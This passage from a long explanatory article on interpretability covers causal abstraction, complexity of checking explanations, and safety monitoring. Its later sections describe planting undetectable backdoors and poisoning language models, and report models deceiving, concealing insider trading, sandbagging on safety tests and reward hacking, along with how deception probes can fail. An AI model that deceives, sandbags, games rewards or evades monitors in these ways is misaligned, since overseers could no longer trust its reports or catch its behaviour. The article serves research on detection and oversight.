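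| Reduce the mistakes on extreme inputs | Yes, by changing 0.99 to 0.999 | No, since it has no weights |

An engineer needs the weights to correct the network, but a psychologist who wants to know whether it compares the pairs separately before comparing the results needs the three gates and would have to work them out from the circuit.

A causal abstraction can also involve many neurons and still be simple, because its size depends on the number of variables and rules in the causal model. For example, one variable can represent all 24 neurons behind the choice of "are". It is 1 if their activations add up to more than 1, and 0 otherwise. The causal model would be no larger if the signal came from 24,000 neurons.

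But some of the complexity may only have moved into the alignment map. "Add up the 24 neurons and check whether the total is above 1" is a short instruction. If the map were instead a long list of the activity patterns for which the variable is 1, the causal model would look just as simple, but anyone applying it to the network would need the list.

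## Ruling out causal models that would fit any network

An alignment map can be so complex that researchers learn nothing about the network from the causal model attached to it. In the extreme case, the map is a list that a researcher can fill in to fit any causal model. Sutter and colleagues proved that such a map exists for almost any network that does its task correctly.

### A map that does all the work

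The spam filter from the first section shows how. It has three neurons, A, B and C, and flags a message if A + B − C is above 1.5, which happens whenever the message contains a link. L is 1 if there is a link, and U is 1 if the sender is unknown.

A different algorithm for the same job computes V, which is 1 if L and U differ, and then flags the message if V and U differ. It makes the right decision on all four messages because using U twice cancels it out. Neuron B is 1 exactly when V is 1, but patching B doesn't have the same effects as changing V. If a message has no link and a known sender, setting V to 1 in the algorithm gets it flagged, but setting B to 1 in the network only raises the score to 1, which is too low.

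A researcher can make the algorithm pass every patching test anyway by choosing a strange enough map. Number the messages:

1. No link, known sender.
2. No link, unknown sender.
3. Link, known sender.
4. Link, unknown sender.

The map replaces the activity of the three neurons with three copies of the message's number, so the activity on message 3 changes from (2, 1, 0) to (3, 3, 3). The first copy stands for V, and a short list gives V the value 1 for messages 2 and 3.

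To patch V from message 3 into message 1, the researcher swaps the first copy and gets (3, 1, 1). No message produces this combination, so the researcher can decide what activity it corresponds to. V is now 1 and U is 0, so the algorithm predicts a flag. The researcher therefore has the map translate (3, 1, 1) into A = 5, B = 0 and C = 0, which the filter flags. There are 12 such mixtures, and for each one the researcher chooses an activity that gives the predicted output. The interchange intervention accuracy is then 100%, although the filter has only added up three numbers that the researcher picked. Any other algorithm that makes the same decisions could get a perfect score in the same way, with a different list of activities.

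### What the theorem assumes

Sutter and colleagues prove that this trick works in general. If the map may be any reversible function of each layer's activity, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- **The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one.** This is true of text, and of images with a fixed number of pixels and colours.
- **Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.** Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights have this property with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.
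- **In every layer, some activity leads to each possible output.** Some language models may be unable to produce certain tokens, but this seems to be rare.
- **The network is large enough.** Each variable in the algorithm needs its own place, in the right order, and every layer needs some room left over.
- **The network solves the task.** Its normal answers have to match the algorithm's.

The proof follows the same steps as the spam filter example. Since no layer gives two different inputs the same state, the map can label each state with a number that identifies the input, and repeat that number in every position. After a patch, the unpatched position still identifies the original input, and the patched position identifies the other one. Together they determine what the algorithm would output, and the map translates the mixture into some activity that makes the network produce that output.

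There is always enough suitable activity for the map to use. If a state leads clearly to one output, tiny changes to it lead to the same output, so a continuous range of states is available. That range contains uncountably many states, but there are only countably many mixtures. Runs without a patch pass through the map and back unchanged, so the network has to solve the task by itself.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

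The theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained different kinds of maps. One kind used the neurons as they were, another could rotate a layer's activity, and the most flexible was a small reversible neural network.

On the equality task, rotations gave much lower scores in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, but flexible maps gave nearly perfect scores in all three. The drop with rotations might lead a researcher to conclude that the network no longer keeps the two comparisons separate by the third layer, but the scores from flexible maps give no evidence for that conclusion.

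One algorithm's score stayed near 50% with every map. This algorithm copies the first object and does all the comparing in a single step at the end. The layers seemed to contain the information the algorithm needed, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were not flexible enough.

The algorithm tested on the name-choosing task has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. In "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the order is ABBA, so the answer is the first name, Juana. The tests used four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest learned the task, but flexible maps reached 100% on all four models even when their weights were random.

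These random models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's last condition. The perfect scores were probably possible because every scored run included a patch, through which the map could supply the answer.

The largest model began to get names right at about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map scored close to 100% throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. Maps with only one or two layers reached 100% later. Rotations came close to 100% only at the end of training, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy. The rotations' scores may therefore reflect what the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but admit that they can't justify it formally.

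### The rock that runs every program

Philosophers already knew a version of this problem. Suppose a program only alternates between two states, red and green, and a rock warming in the sun passes through four physical states. If we label the rock's first and third states "red" and the others "green", the rock has run the program. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object runs every simple program in this sense, and John Searle argued in 1992 that the wall behind him was running a word processor in the same sense.

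David Chalmers replied that the object must also behave correctly in situations that did not arise, such as the program starting in green, so labeling what happened isn't enough. If the program's state has several parts, each must correspond to a separate part of the object, and the causal links between them must match. A rock does not meet these conditions for a program of any complexity.

Patching tests what would happen in other situations, and the theorem's maps pass that test. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's. But the theorem depends on a broad definition of a part. In the spam filter example, the number that stands for V depends on all three neurons. Someone who sides with Chalmers could insist that every variable have its own neurons, and then the theorem would not apply. But this requirement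 would also exclude the trained equality network, where the variables appeared only after a rotation.

### Control without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion but deny that every one of these algorithms explains the network. They say the network does implement them all in a minimal sense, because each map gives its user perfect control. For example, anyone with the list for the spam filter can set V to 1 on message 1 and be sure that the filter will flag it.

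Their reason is that people usually want to know what a system will do with untested inputs, how it will change with more training, or how it will handle a task that nobody has defined exactly. They hardly ever want to explain only a fixed set of its responses at one moment. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who can match pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If the child compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results, as the three-gate model does, the child should also be able to match pairs of arrows that point up or down. The list for the spam filter, by contrast, can't be used to predict how the filter will classify a fifth message.

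An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. Their main tests used new sentences but reused names from the maps' training data. When they trained maps on one set of names and tested them on another, even the flexible maps failed on the random 410-million-weight model. On the trained model, flexible maps still scored 100% and rotations did reasonably well.

New inputs are a weaker test when they closely resemble the old ones. The equality task used random numbers, so practically every test input was new, yet flexible maps still scored above 80% on random networks. This is probably because a flexible map can learn to do the task itself. The random network passes on enough information about the objects for the map to compare them, and once the map has learned to do that, it will also work on new objects. A better map might have learned a rule for names too.

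One remedy is to compare the causal model with the network's normal behaviour. A random language model can't choose the right name, so an algorithm that always chooses it describes the model poorly, whatever the patching score. This comparison doesn't help to choose between two algorithms that both solve the task. To do that, a researcher needs an experiment for which the two algorithms imply different results, and a map that can't be adjusted to fit the result.

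### Linear maps can mislead too

The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This would rule out the list for the spam filter, but it might also rule out real mechanisms. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small networks, trained to repeat a series of symbols, that store a symbol's identity in the direction of the activity and its position in the size of the activity, which no rotation can separate. However, they knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map.

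*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also produce false results. In a simple version of its example, a language model writes "are" if an internal number s is above 0, and "is" otherwise. Another internal number, g, is −1 after "The man" and 1 after "The woman", but nothing later in the model uses it. Both subjects are singular, so s is −1 in both cases.

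Now suppose the alignment map describes the model's state with g and a new number, w = s − 2g. Patching g then means changing it while keeping w fixed. Patching g from "The woman" into "The man" raises g by 2, so s has to rise by 4, to 3, and the model writes "are". Patching in the other direction lowers s to −5, and the model writes "is". Both results fit a causal model in which women take plural verbs, although g has no effect on the verb in normal use.

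Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction in the activity separates two groups of inputs cleanly enough and another direction reliably changes the output. They then find a parasite feature linking gender to verb number in Pythia 1B.

That causal model is implausible, since the real model normally writes "The woman is". Their other case is more worrying because the causal model is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, and it might do so by storing a variable for whether to carry a one. If so, patching that variable from 18 + 11, which doesn't require a carry, into 27 + 64, which does, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

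The researchers could not locate the supposed carry variable with rotations, but they could with a slightly more flexible linear map, which also worked on sums they had kept out of its training. When they removed the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random dimensions left it at 99.1%. The model could apparently add without the variable, although the researchers note that other parts may have compensated. They could also use the same signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which makes it look less like a real carry.

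This case is a problem for anyone who relies on prediction alone. The causal model gave the right sums without patches and predicted the effects of patches on new sums, but the ablation still cast doubt on it. The researchers also suggest plotting where the activity from normal inputs lies. In a genuine case of subject-verb agreement, activity for singular subjects already lay in the region where the model writes singular verbs. For the parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

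Another option is to limit how far a map can stretch the activity. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines a network's representations using linear maps that can't lengthen any vector, though it does not present this as an answer to the theorem. If neither an alignment map nor its inverse could lengthen a vector, only rotations and reflections would remain, which would rule out the map that used w = s − 2g. Parasite features could still occur. For example, if g were −3 for "The man" and 3 for "The woman", patching along a direction at 45 degrees to g and s would raise s from −1 to 2. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that, under stricter conditions, parasite features can be found using rotations too.

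### Counting the length of the map

All these restrictions limit the type of map, but a map of a permitted type can still be long. Applying the causal model to the network requires the map, so any simplicity requirement should cover both the model and the map.

Minimum description length is a way to measure this. It adds the number of bits (yes-or-no choices) needed to write down an explanation to the number needed to correct its mistakes. By this measure, the best explanation has the smallest total.

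Suppose a researcher has run 1,000 patching tests, each with two possible results. Writing down the results without an explanation takes 1,000 bits. The researcher has three candidate maps and a causal model that takes 40 bits to describe. Stating how many errors an explanation makes takes 10 bits, and identifying each one takes another 10, because 10 bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

| Map | Bits for the causal model | Bits for the map | Errors | Bits for the errors | Total |
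|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 40 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 250 |
| Flexible | 40 | 300 | 2 | 30 | 370 |
| List of every case | 40 | 5,000 | 0 | 10 | 5,050 |

The simple map wins despite making the most errors. The list makes no errors but is five times as long as the results it is supposed to explain.

More evidence can justify a more complicated map. With 100,000 tests and the same error rates, identifying each error takes 17 bits. The simple map makes 1,000 errors, for a total of 17,157 bits, while the flexible map makes 200, for a total of 3,757. The list has to grow with the number of tests, so it reaches about 500,000 bits and never becomes worthwhile.

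*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, its description length, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. These measures can rank explanations differently. For example, researchers often use a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to break a network's activity into features, and prefer few features to be active at once. This preference encourages splitting one feature into many specialised ones. Minimising description length discourages such splitting, because picking a feature out of a longer list takes more bits.

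They recommend qualities drawn from several philosophical accounts of explanation, and count simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important for choosing between explanations. An explanation is fruitful if it succeeds with data that was not available when it was proposed, and hard to vary if small changes would make it less accurate or more complicated. The list for the spam filter is neither fruitful nor hard to vary. It makes no predictions about new messages, and if a patch gave an unexpected result, the researcher could change one entry and leave the rest alone.

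They concede that the field has not agreed on how to measure simplicity. It is also unclear how to measure the length of an explanation that is part English and part trained map.

### Scoring an explanation by the proof it makes possible

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are hopeful about a method that avoids some of this difficulty. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) used explanations to prove that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy. It scored each explanation by how much computation the proof needed and how close the guaranteed accuracy came to the model's actual accuracy.

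They studied small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, anyone can prove the model's exact accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million possible lists, without understanding how it works. But suppose the explanation is that the model attends more to larger numbers and copies the one it attends to most. A proof could then check how much more the model attends to one number than another for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs, check the copying separately, and calculate the worst case when the two steps combine.

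A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the proof has to hold for the model's actual weights. If the model did not favor larger numbers, the proof would only guarantee a low accuracy. Gross and colleagues found that the tightness of the guarantee could be used to grade an explanation's faithfulness, and that better understanding led to shorter proofs. A map that lists every case would not help, because checking the list would take at least as long as running the model on every input.

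The method has not yet worked on large models, mainly because the proof has to allow for the worst possible error from any part of the calculation left unexplained. Suppose an explanation ignores 1,000 small terms, each of which may shift a score by 0.01 in either direction. In the worst case they shift it by 10, but if their directions are random, the total shift is typically about 0.3. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might accept estimates of the typical case instead of strict proofs. That would make the method more practical, but it would no longer guarantee that a bad explanation can't mislead.

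### Whether a shorter explanation is more likely to be true

Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard simplicity as a sign of truth. Van Fraassen argues in *The Scientific Image* that simplicity is a reason to use a theory but not to believe it.

A short description that fits many results is good evidence of a real pattern. In the example with 1,000 tests, the simple map reduced the results to 250 bits. Of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of results, fewer than 2²⁵¹ can have a description that short. If the results had been coin flips, the chance that any explanation would shorten them so much would be less than 1 in 2⁷⁴⁹, so the map has almost certainly found a real pattern.

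This only works if the researcher fixes the language of the explanations before seeing the results. Otherwise someone could invent a single word that means "the list of 5,000 bits" and claim to have the shortest explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation's length relative to a background theory, which could supply the fixed language, but interpretability has little settled theory.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also argue from how networks learn, citing evidence that both people and neural networks tend to learn compressed solutions. There are also signs that when a network starts to do well on new inputs, a general algorithm is replacing answers the network had memorised. If this is typical, a short explanation is more likely to be true of a network that generalises well. This argument does not support short explanations of random networks, or of trained networks that rely on many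 unrelated shortcuts.

Even a real pattern in the test results may not reflect the mechanism that the network normally uses. The parasite feature in Llama needed only a linear map and a simple causal model, and it predicted the effects of patching well. A preference for short descriptions would have favoured this explanation over a messier account of how Llama adds. But Llama still added correctly after the researchers removed the feature, which counted against that explanation.

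## Whether coarser explanations are easier to find and check

A researcher who accepts a short causal model and a simple alignment map still has to find them and show that they are right. The proofs that circuits are hard to find concern the smallest circuit, so they may not cover coarse explanations. Finding an explanation that is good enough for the purpose and proving that a given explanation holds are separate tasks that also take effort.

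If an explanation can be any size, researchers don't have to find the smallest one, since the whole network is trivially faithful. But they still have to look for an explanation that a person can read, and then test it.

For a single input, the hardness that Adolfi and colleagues proved comes entirely from requiring the circuit to be small, so accepting a larger circuit avoids it. But if the circuit has to work on every possible input, checking it still requires searching for an input on which it fails.

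### A one-line explanation that is hard to check

That search can be hard even for the coarsest explanation, which is that a network always outputs 0. We can prove this by turning a logical formula into a network.

Suppose p and q can each be true (1) or false (0), and a formula sets three conditions:

1. p is true or q is true.
2. p is false or q is true.
3. q is false.

One neuron checks each condition. Its activity is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds:

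c₁ = ReLU(1 − p − q)
c₂ = ReLU(p − q)
c₃ = ReLU(q)

The output is y = ReLU(1 − c₁ − c₂ − c₃), which is 1 only if no condition fails.

| p | q | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No choice of p and q meets all three conditions, so the one-line explanation is correct. Without the third condition, y would be 1 whenever q is true, and the explanation would be wrong.

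The same method works for any list of conditions like these, with one neuron for each. The explanation "the output is always 0" is then correct exactly when no input satisfies all the conditions. Deciding whether this is so is coNP-complete, so checking the explanation over all inputs is coNP-hard. With 300 variables, a table of all inputs would have about 10⁹⁰ rows.

Allowing a small numerical error doesn't make checking easier. The output is either 0 or 1, so checking that it is always below 0.5 is just as hard as checking that it is always 0.

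More informative explanations have the same problem. Suppose somebody adds to the invented spam filter a formula network that reads other features of the message and adds 2y to the score. The filter still flags every message with a link. A message without a link now scores 2y, so the filter flags it only if the message satisfies the formula. To confirm that the filter flags messages with links and no others, a researcher would have to show that no message satisfies the formula.

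Finding an adequate explanation is also hard if the researcher has to be certain of it. A method that could always find a correct one-line explanation, or report that there was none, would also determine whether any given formula network ever outputs 1. Guessing is much easier, since ten runs might be enough to suggest "always 0".

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) similarly proves that it is coNP-hard to check whether a proposed explanation of a classifier's decision is sufficient, necessary or complete.

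### Text of any length

Explanations of language models are even harder to check if they have to cover texts of every length. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study simplified transformers in which each position attends to only one other. They prove that checking whether such a model ever accepts a text is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. It is equally hard to check whether two transformers always agree, as someone might want to do when offering a smaller transformer as an explanation of a larger one.

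EXPSPACE-complete problems have been proved to have no fast solution. Most computer scientists believe the same of coNP-complete problems, but no one has proved it. The failing text may also be too long to write down. Small transformers of this kind can count to 2^(2ᴺ), which has 309 digits when N = 10, and some accept only texts of comparable length or longer.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that no algorithm can answer the question in every case if the numbers inside a transformer can have unlimited precision. Real models use limited precision and accept texts only up to some maximum length, so a single run can confirm any counterexample. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, too many to check one by one.

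### Checking a causal model's interventions

A causal model with internal variables must also predict the effects of interventions, and these predictions take less work to check when the model is coarser. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) describes a basic check that compares about 2²ⁿ pairs of variable sets for a coarse model with n variables. This requires 64 comparisons for three variables, about a million for ten and about a trillion for twenty. A researcher who cares about only some interventions can check fewer pairs.

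In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) prove that when a coarse model is only approximately right, and each of its variables has its own group of low-level variables, they can construct an altered low-level model that the coarse one describes exactly. The construction takes time polynomial in the number of interventions multiplied by the number of possible inputs, but a network with just 100 binary inputs already has about 10³⁰ possible inputs.

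*Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (2022) distinguishes finding a map between two given models from the harder task of finding the map and the coarse model together. Distributed alignment search automates only the first task, so the coarse causal model must already be supplied.

### What random tests can establish

Testing an explanation on random inputs takes much less work than proving it. If an explanation fails on a share r of inputs, the chance that it passes n random tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a researcher can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

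The number of tests needed doesn't depend on the size of the network or the kind of explanation. Sampling therefore works even for the largest models, and a minimal circuit needs as many tests as a three-gate model. The bound also applies to interchange intervention accuracy, as long as the researcher draws the patching tests at random.

Suppose a network misbehaves only in response to a trigger that appears in one input in a billion. The chance that 3,000 random tests include the trigger is about 3 in a million. A researcher would need about 3 billion tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A service that handles a billion messages a day would receive the trigger about once a day, or more often if somebody learned what it was.

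Short explanations do need fewer tests if the researcher chooses the explanation after seeing the results, because a wrong one is more likely to pass by luck when there are more candidates. There are at most 2ᵇ explanations of b bits. Allowing for all of them, an explanation must pass about (0.69b + 3)/r tests to show that its failure rate is below r. In the earlier comparison of alignment maps, the causal model and the simple map took 140 bits together. An explanation of that length would need about 100,000 tests to show a failure rate below 0.1%, while one as long as the list of every case, at 5,040 bits, would need about 3.5 million. The researcher can avoid these extra tests by testing the chosen explanation on 3,000 fresh inputs.

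### Eleven blocks or fifteen

The scope of an explanation can change what it must include. Simas studied a digit-recognition program that needs 11 of its 16 image blocks for 510 held-out images, but 15 for all possible inputs. Four of the five blocks left out of the 11-block set can affect a prediction. For each of the four, Simas gives two inputs that differ only in that block and receive different predictions.

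Requiring an explanation to work for all inputs also removes rival explanations. Five sets of 11 blocks work for the held-out images, but only one set of 15 works for all inputs. Simas proves that the smallest set is unique when every combination of input values is possible. This set consists of the inputs that can change the decision while the others stay fixed.

The program's decision tree divides the possible inputs into only 121 groups, so Simas could check them all with at most 7,260 comparisons between pairs of groups. The check includes inputs that look nothing like handwriting, so the 11-block set may still be good enough for someone who will only scan real digits.

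Checking a single removal is coNP-complete in general. The proof adds an extra input to a program that evaluates a logical formula. When the extra input is 0, the program accepts. When it is 1, the program accepts only if the formula is true. An engineer can therefore safely remove the extra input only if the formula is true for every assignment.

Leaving an input out of an explanation requires proof that the remaining inputs preserve the network's decisions. Keeping an unnecessary input requires no such proof, because the full set of inputs always preserves them. This favours adequate explanations over minimal ones, at least when the researcher is unsure about a detail. But a researcher who gives a coarse explanation is claiming that the many details it omits don't matter.

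### Merging outputs and neurons

Researchers in formal verification use coarse models to shorten proofs. One approach is to ask a coarser question about the output. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) gives the example of a robot that reads road signs. A verifier computes that, for slightly altered versions of an image, the score for "stop" lies between 1 and 3 and the score for "yield" between 2 and 4. Because these ranges overlap, the verifier can't determine which sign the network will choose. But if no other sign can score as high as 2, it can prove that the network will choose either "stop" or "yield".

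That may be enough to guarantee that the robot slows down. The verifier can stop there, whereas a proof about the exact sign would require dividing the problem into smaller cases. But in the worst case, the coarser question takes as much work as the original one and remains NP-hard.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, merge neurons that behave alike before looking for a set of pixels that is enough to guarantee a network's prediction when the other pixels change slightly. The resulting smaller network gives a range for each output that always contains the original network's output.

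In a simplified example from the paper, a network with three hidden neurons predicts class 2, and the question is whether fixing one of its inputs guarantees that prediction.

| Neurons merged | Range for class 1 | Range for class 2 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | None, since the ranges overlap |
| Two of the three | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | The input is enough |

Any guarantee the merged network gives also holds for the original. If the ranges overlap, the algorithm looks for an input on which the merged network might predict another class, and runs the original on it. If the original also predicts another class, the pixel under test has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise the merging was too coarse, so the algorithm separates some neurons and tries again. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds another 10% each time.

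The table gives average times per image. The last column shows how often two popular sampling-based methods found a set of pixels that was enough.

| Images | Time without merging | Time with merging | Time saved | Sampling methods' success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 208 s | 122 s | 41% | 22% and 25% |
| Small photographs | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 36% | 0% and 3% |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 56% | 6% and 17% |

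These savings are useful but don't change how fast the problem grows. The digit network had only 1,400 hidden neurons, and the proofs allowed the other pixels to change by at most 0.01. For the photographs, the limit was 0.001.

Merging helps more when the user doesn't insist on a minimal explanation. When the researchers stopped both methods after 100 seconds on the digits, the average explanation had 204 pixels with merging and 409 without. Each explanation was already proven sufficient, though the algorithm might have shortened it further with more time.

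### Averages over a dataset

Some explanations with guarantees are easy to find. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) study sets of input features that are enough to predict a model's decisions with a chosen average probability over a fixed dataset.

Suppose a bank's model accepts eight of ten loan applicants. Four of the ten live in one district, where the model accepts Ana and one other applicant and rejects the remaining two. An applicant chosen at random from all ten has an 80% chance of getting the same decision as Ana, but the chance falls to 50% if we choose only from her district. Adding her district to an explanation that included no facts about her therefore makes the explanation worse.

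But the average over all ten applicants rises from 68% to 80%, because everyone outside the district gets the same decision. Bassan and colleagues prove that adding a feature never lowers this average, so a greedy algorithm always ends at a subset-minimal explanation, as it does for circuits with a monotonic test. The algorithm takes polynomial time for any model that runs quickly, including a neural network. Finding a subset-minimal explanation of one person's decision, however, is NP-hard even with a fixed dataset.

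This reverses the pattern for circuits, where explaining every input is harder than explaining one. The patterns differ because "global" here means an average over listed examples, so nobody has to rule out failures on other inputs.

The paper also covers the opposite question of which features are enough to change decisions when they vary. If the features are independent, a fast algorithm can find a set of such features that is larger than the smallest possible set by at most a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of examples. For a single decision, no fast algorithm can guarantee any such limit unless P = NP.

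The guarantees are only as informative as the dataset. If it has many features and few examples, two examples may rarely agree on more than a handful of features. A small set of features can then score well because the calculation compares each example only with itself. These explanations also concern a model's inputs, and the proofs do not apply to causal models of its internal parts.

### Backdoors that no explanation can reveal

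The hard cases in complexity proofs may be rare in ordinary networks, but someone could build one on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a backdoor, a hidden rule that lets it get any application approved by slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could then sell these changes to applicants.

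One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a message. The altered model changes its decision when the input contains a valid signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. Someone who lacks the key and can only submit inputs and see the results has no realistic chance of finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

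An auditor who can read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give other constructions for two simple types of model, including a network with one hidden layer. The company follows the normal training procedure on the normal data but secretly chooses the starting numbers that are supposed to be random. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can tell the result from an honestly trained model, even with all the weights and training data.

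This limits every kind of explanation, so a minimal circuit has no advantage here over a coarse explanation. If a method for finding circuits or causal models gave noticeably different results for honest and backdoored models, running it would be an efficient way to tell them apart, which the proof rules out.

The proof for auditors with full access does not cover language models. The bank also has some defences that don't require detecting the backdoor. It could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company used them, or add noise to each application before giving it to the model. Adding noise only works if the bank knows roughly how much the company changes an application.

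Backdoors are easier to recover if the attacker can only mislabel training examples. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) points out that a model trained on such examples has to learn the trigger rule from them. A defender with full access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way.

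Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded. When the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and random sampling is unlikely to find them if the trigger is rare.

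### Which guarantees are feasible

Whether researchers can check an explanation depends mostly on its scope and on how many errors they tolerate.

| Scope | No errors | A small share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| One input or a short list | Feasible, by running every case | Feasible |
| Small changes to one input | Feasible for small networks with a verifier, but hard in general | Feasible, by sampling the changes |
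| A distribution of inputs | Not feasible by sampling, which can miss rare failures | Feasible, with about 3,000 tests for a limit of 0.1% |
| Every input up to a fixed length | Feasible if there are few inputs or the model has helpful structure, but coNP-hard in general | Feasible by sampling, but rarely useful |
| Text of any length | Not feasible in general | Requires choosing a distribution first |
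| Inputs chosen by an attacker | As hard as covering every input the attacker could use | An average gives no protection |

A low error rate across all possible inputs is rarely useful because almost all of those inputs are meaningless. An explanation could be right about 99.9% of all 100-token strings and wrong about every sentence anyone would write.

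## Choosing the level of detail for a safety question

How much an explanation has to cover, and in how much detail, depends on how someone will use it. Most decisions about a language model don't require a guarantee about every text it might receive, and nobody can give one. Five questions come up often in safety work.

| Question | What the answer must cover | Decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
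| Is this output suspicious? | One output at a time, across all the model's traffic | Whether to block it or ask a person to look |
| What can we change to stop a behaviour? | Every situation that sets the behaviour off | What to alter in the model, its prompt or its training data |
| Does the model have a hidden goal? | Many kinds of conversation | Whether to release the model or retrain it |
| How will it behave in new conditions? | Inputs unlike those in the tests | Where people may use it |
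| Is a dangerous behaviour absent? | Every input the model could receive | Whether to do without other safeguards |

### Is this output suspicious?

A monitor has to check every message with little compute, and its alarms have to be right often enough that people keep reading them. It doesn't have to show how the model produced the output. The usual tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a layer's activity by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is above a cutoff. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on labelled examples.

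Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a probe on simple examples in which they told Llama 3.3 70B to be honest or to deceive. They tested it on harder cases, such as the model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. With the cutoff set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses, but they still judged it too weak to be a robust defence.

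Suppose a service produces a million responses a day and 100 of them are deceptive. This probe would catch at least 95 of those, but it would also flag about 10,000 harmless responses, so only about one in a hundred flagged responses would be deceptive. The probe is accurate enough to choose which responses a slower check should examine, but not to justify punishing a user.

Probes for misuse work similarly. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) found that probes could spot conversations that might lead to serious harm about as well as medium-sized language models could, with roughly a millionth of the computation.

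A probe can fail by tracking something that is only correlated with its target. Suppose every deceptive example in a training set is about money and no honest one is. Let d be 1 if a response is deceptive and m be 1 if it is about money. A probe that computes 0.2d + 0.8m, with a cutoff of 0.5, sorts these examples perfectly. But it flags an honest answer about mortgages, which scores 0.8, and misses a deceptive answer about medicine, which scores 0.2. Finding the problem requires testing the probe on honest responses about money or deceptive responses about other topics, because it sorts any example like the training ones correctly.

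A more interpretable probe may not avoid such mistakes. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared ordinary probes for detecting harmful intent in messages with probes limited to a few features from a sparse autoencoder, a second model that breaks activity into separate features. The team had predicted that the sparse probes would cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this was largely false. The essay also mentions a partial exception, a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which autoencoder features did better at detecting personal information, though not on English text alone.

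Work on better probes now extends to AI agents. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company built probes that detect the signal in real time.

A minimal circuit would be of little use to any of these monitors. Somebody would have to find one for each suspicious output, and it would show which components produced the words but not whether the words were a lie. A monitor can also use a signal that plays no part in causing the behaviour, as a doctor can diagnose measles from a rash, but an engineer who wants to stop the behaviour has to change something that causes it.

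### What can be changed to stop a behaviour?

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an attempt to find such a cause. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions in a set. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1%.

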